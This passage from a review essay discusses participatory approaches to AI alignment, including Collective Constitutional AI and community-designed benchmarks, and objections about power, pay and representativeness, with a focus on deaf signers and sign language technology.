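These results show that public input can change a model without making it less capable. But the test measures stereotyping, not whether disabled people find the model's answers useful. Huang and colleagues also could not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that this still needed study. Oddly, the public model's opinions matched those of Americans slightly less well across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion.

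### Later projects

*Chain of Alignment* (2024) used a similar process to set objectives for chatbot conversations about mental health. The researchers picked the subject, and a representative sample of Americans proposed more than 1,000 statements about good and bad outcomes. Only about ten people voted on each statement, and software predicted how everyone else would have voted. Such predictions are risky for a small group with unusual views. The participants also represented the general public rather than people with mental illness.

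Two projects from 2025 give particular communities more influence over how to judge a model. *CALMA* (2025) tries to find out which qualities matter to a group before asking how much of each the group wants. It shares similar aims with STELA, but describes STELA as working from conversations that researchers had selected and themes set in advance. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), community members and health experts decided together what a test of health care chatbots should measure. Benchmarks influence models indirectly, because developers compete for high scores, as researchers did for years on PHOENIX's weather forecasts. If deaf people had designed that benchmark, the competition might have produced more useful systems.

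### Objections to participation

Critics often complain that participation gives people a hearing but no power. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), which compares published guidance with developers' practice, found 26 organizations that encourage giving affected communities more control over AI design, but their advice isn't binding. Participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* voted on principles but not on whether to release the model, and Google didn't say that its advisory committee could delay a release. Before starting work, a developer could put in writing which decisions participants will make, including whether to stop, and promise to explain publicly whenever it overrules them. But making an unwilling company give up control would take a law or a customer who insists on it, because no research method can do so.

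Participation can also be unpaid work for someone else's benefit. The five signers who judged avatars for *SeRV* received no money. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) recommends paying participants so that a project doesn't exploit them. Others have done so:

- Bergman and colleagues paid $75 an hour.
- *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation* paid native deaf signers about $40 an hour to rate translations.
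- Kamikubo and colleagues gave a $50 gift card for a two-hour session.

Even when projects pay deaf researchers, there are still few of them, and Desai and colleagues warn that they may feel that refusing a project harms their community. Published results can spare them some of this work. Kamikubo and colleagues released their participants' questions, so other teams can start with those instead of asking deaf experts to write them again.

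A third objection is that a few people or organizations end up speaking for everyone. All the signers in the study by Kamikubo and colleagues had a university degree, compared with about 23% of deaf adults in the United States. Conferences can include more people. The first SLxAI Summit on sign language technology, which Boston University's Deaf Center hosted in April 2026, drew 220 people from more than 50 organizations. But people who attend a technology conference aren't a representative sample either. Small groups are good at thinking of options that outsiders would miss, so a better approach would be to have them suggest the options. Researchers could then present those options to a much larger and more varied group, in a signed survey that included "none of these". The survey would still miss people whom researchers couldn't recruit.

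Deaf people will also disagree, however well researchers consult them. One ASL expert in the paired sessions feared that AI could be "a form of genocide" if it reduced the variety of signing, but also hoped it would do more good than harm. Most of the signers surveyed wanted automatic translation. Some disagreements come from a vague question. The deaf raters in *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation* often disagreed about the quality of a translation, which the researchers attributed to a lack of clear criteria. The raters could help write them. Other disagreements reflect different needs, and a phone can accommodate many of these by letting each person turn a feature on or off.

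Individual settings don't help when one person's choice affects everyone else. If a hospital spends its budget on avatars, patients who want interpreters lose them. Voting may not be fair either. *Envisioning Communities* gives the example of a majority voting to put a polluting factory next to other people's homes. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks how communities with different ideas of a good life can have a real part in writing the rules for the models that serve them. None of these projects resolves cases where those communities must share one system or budget.
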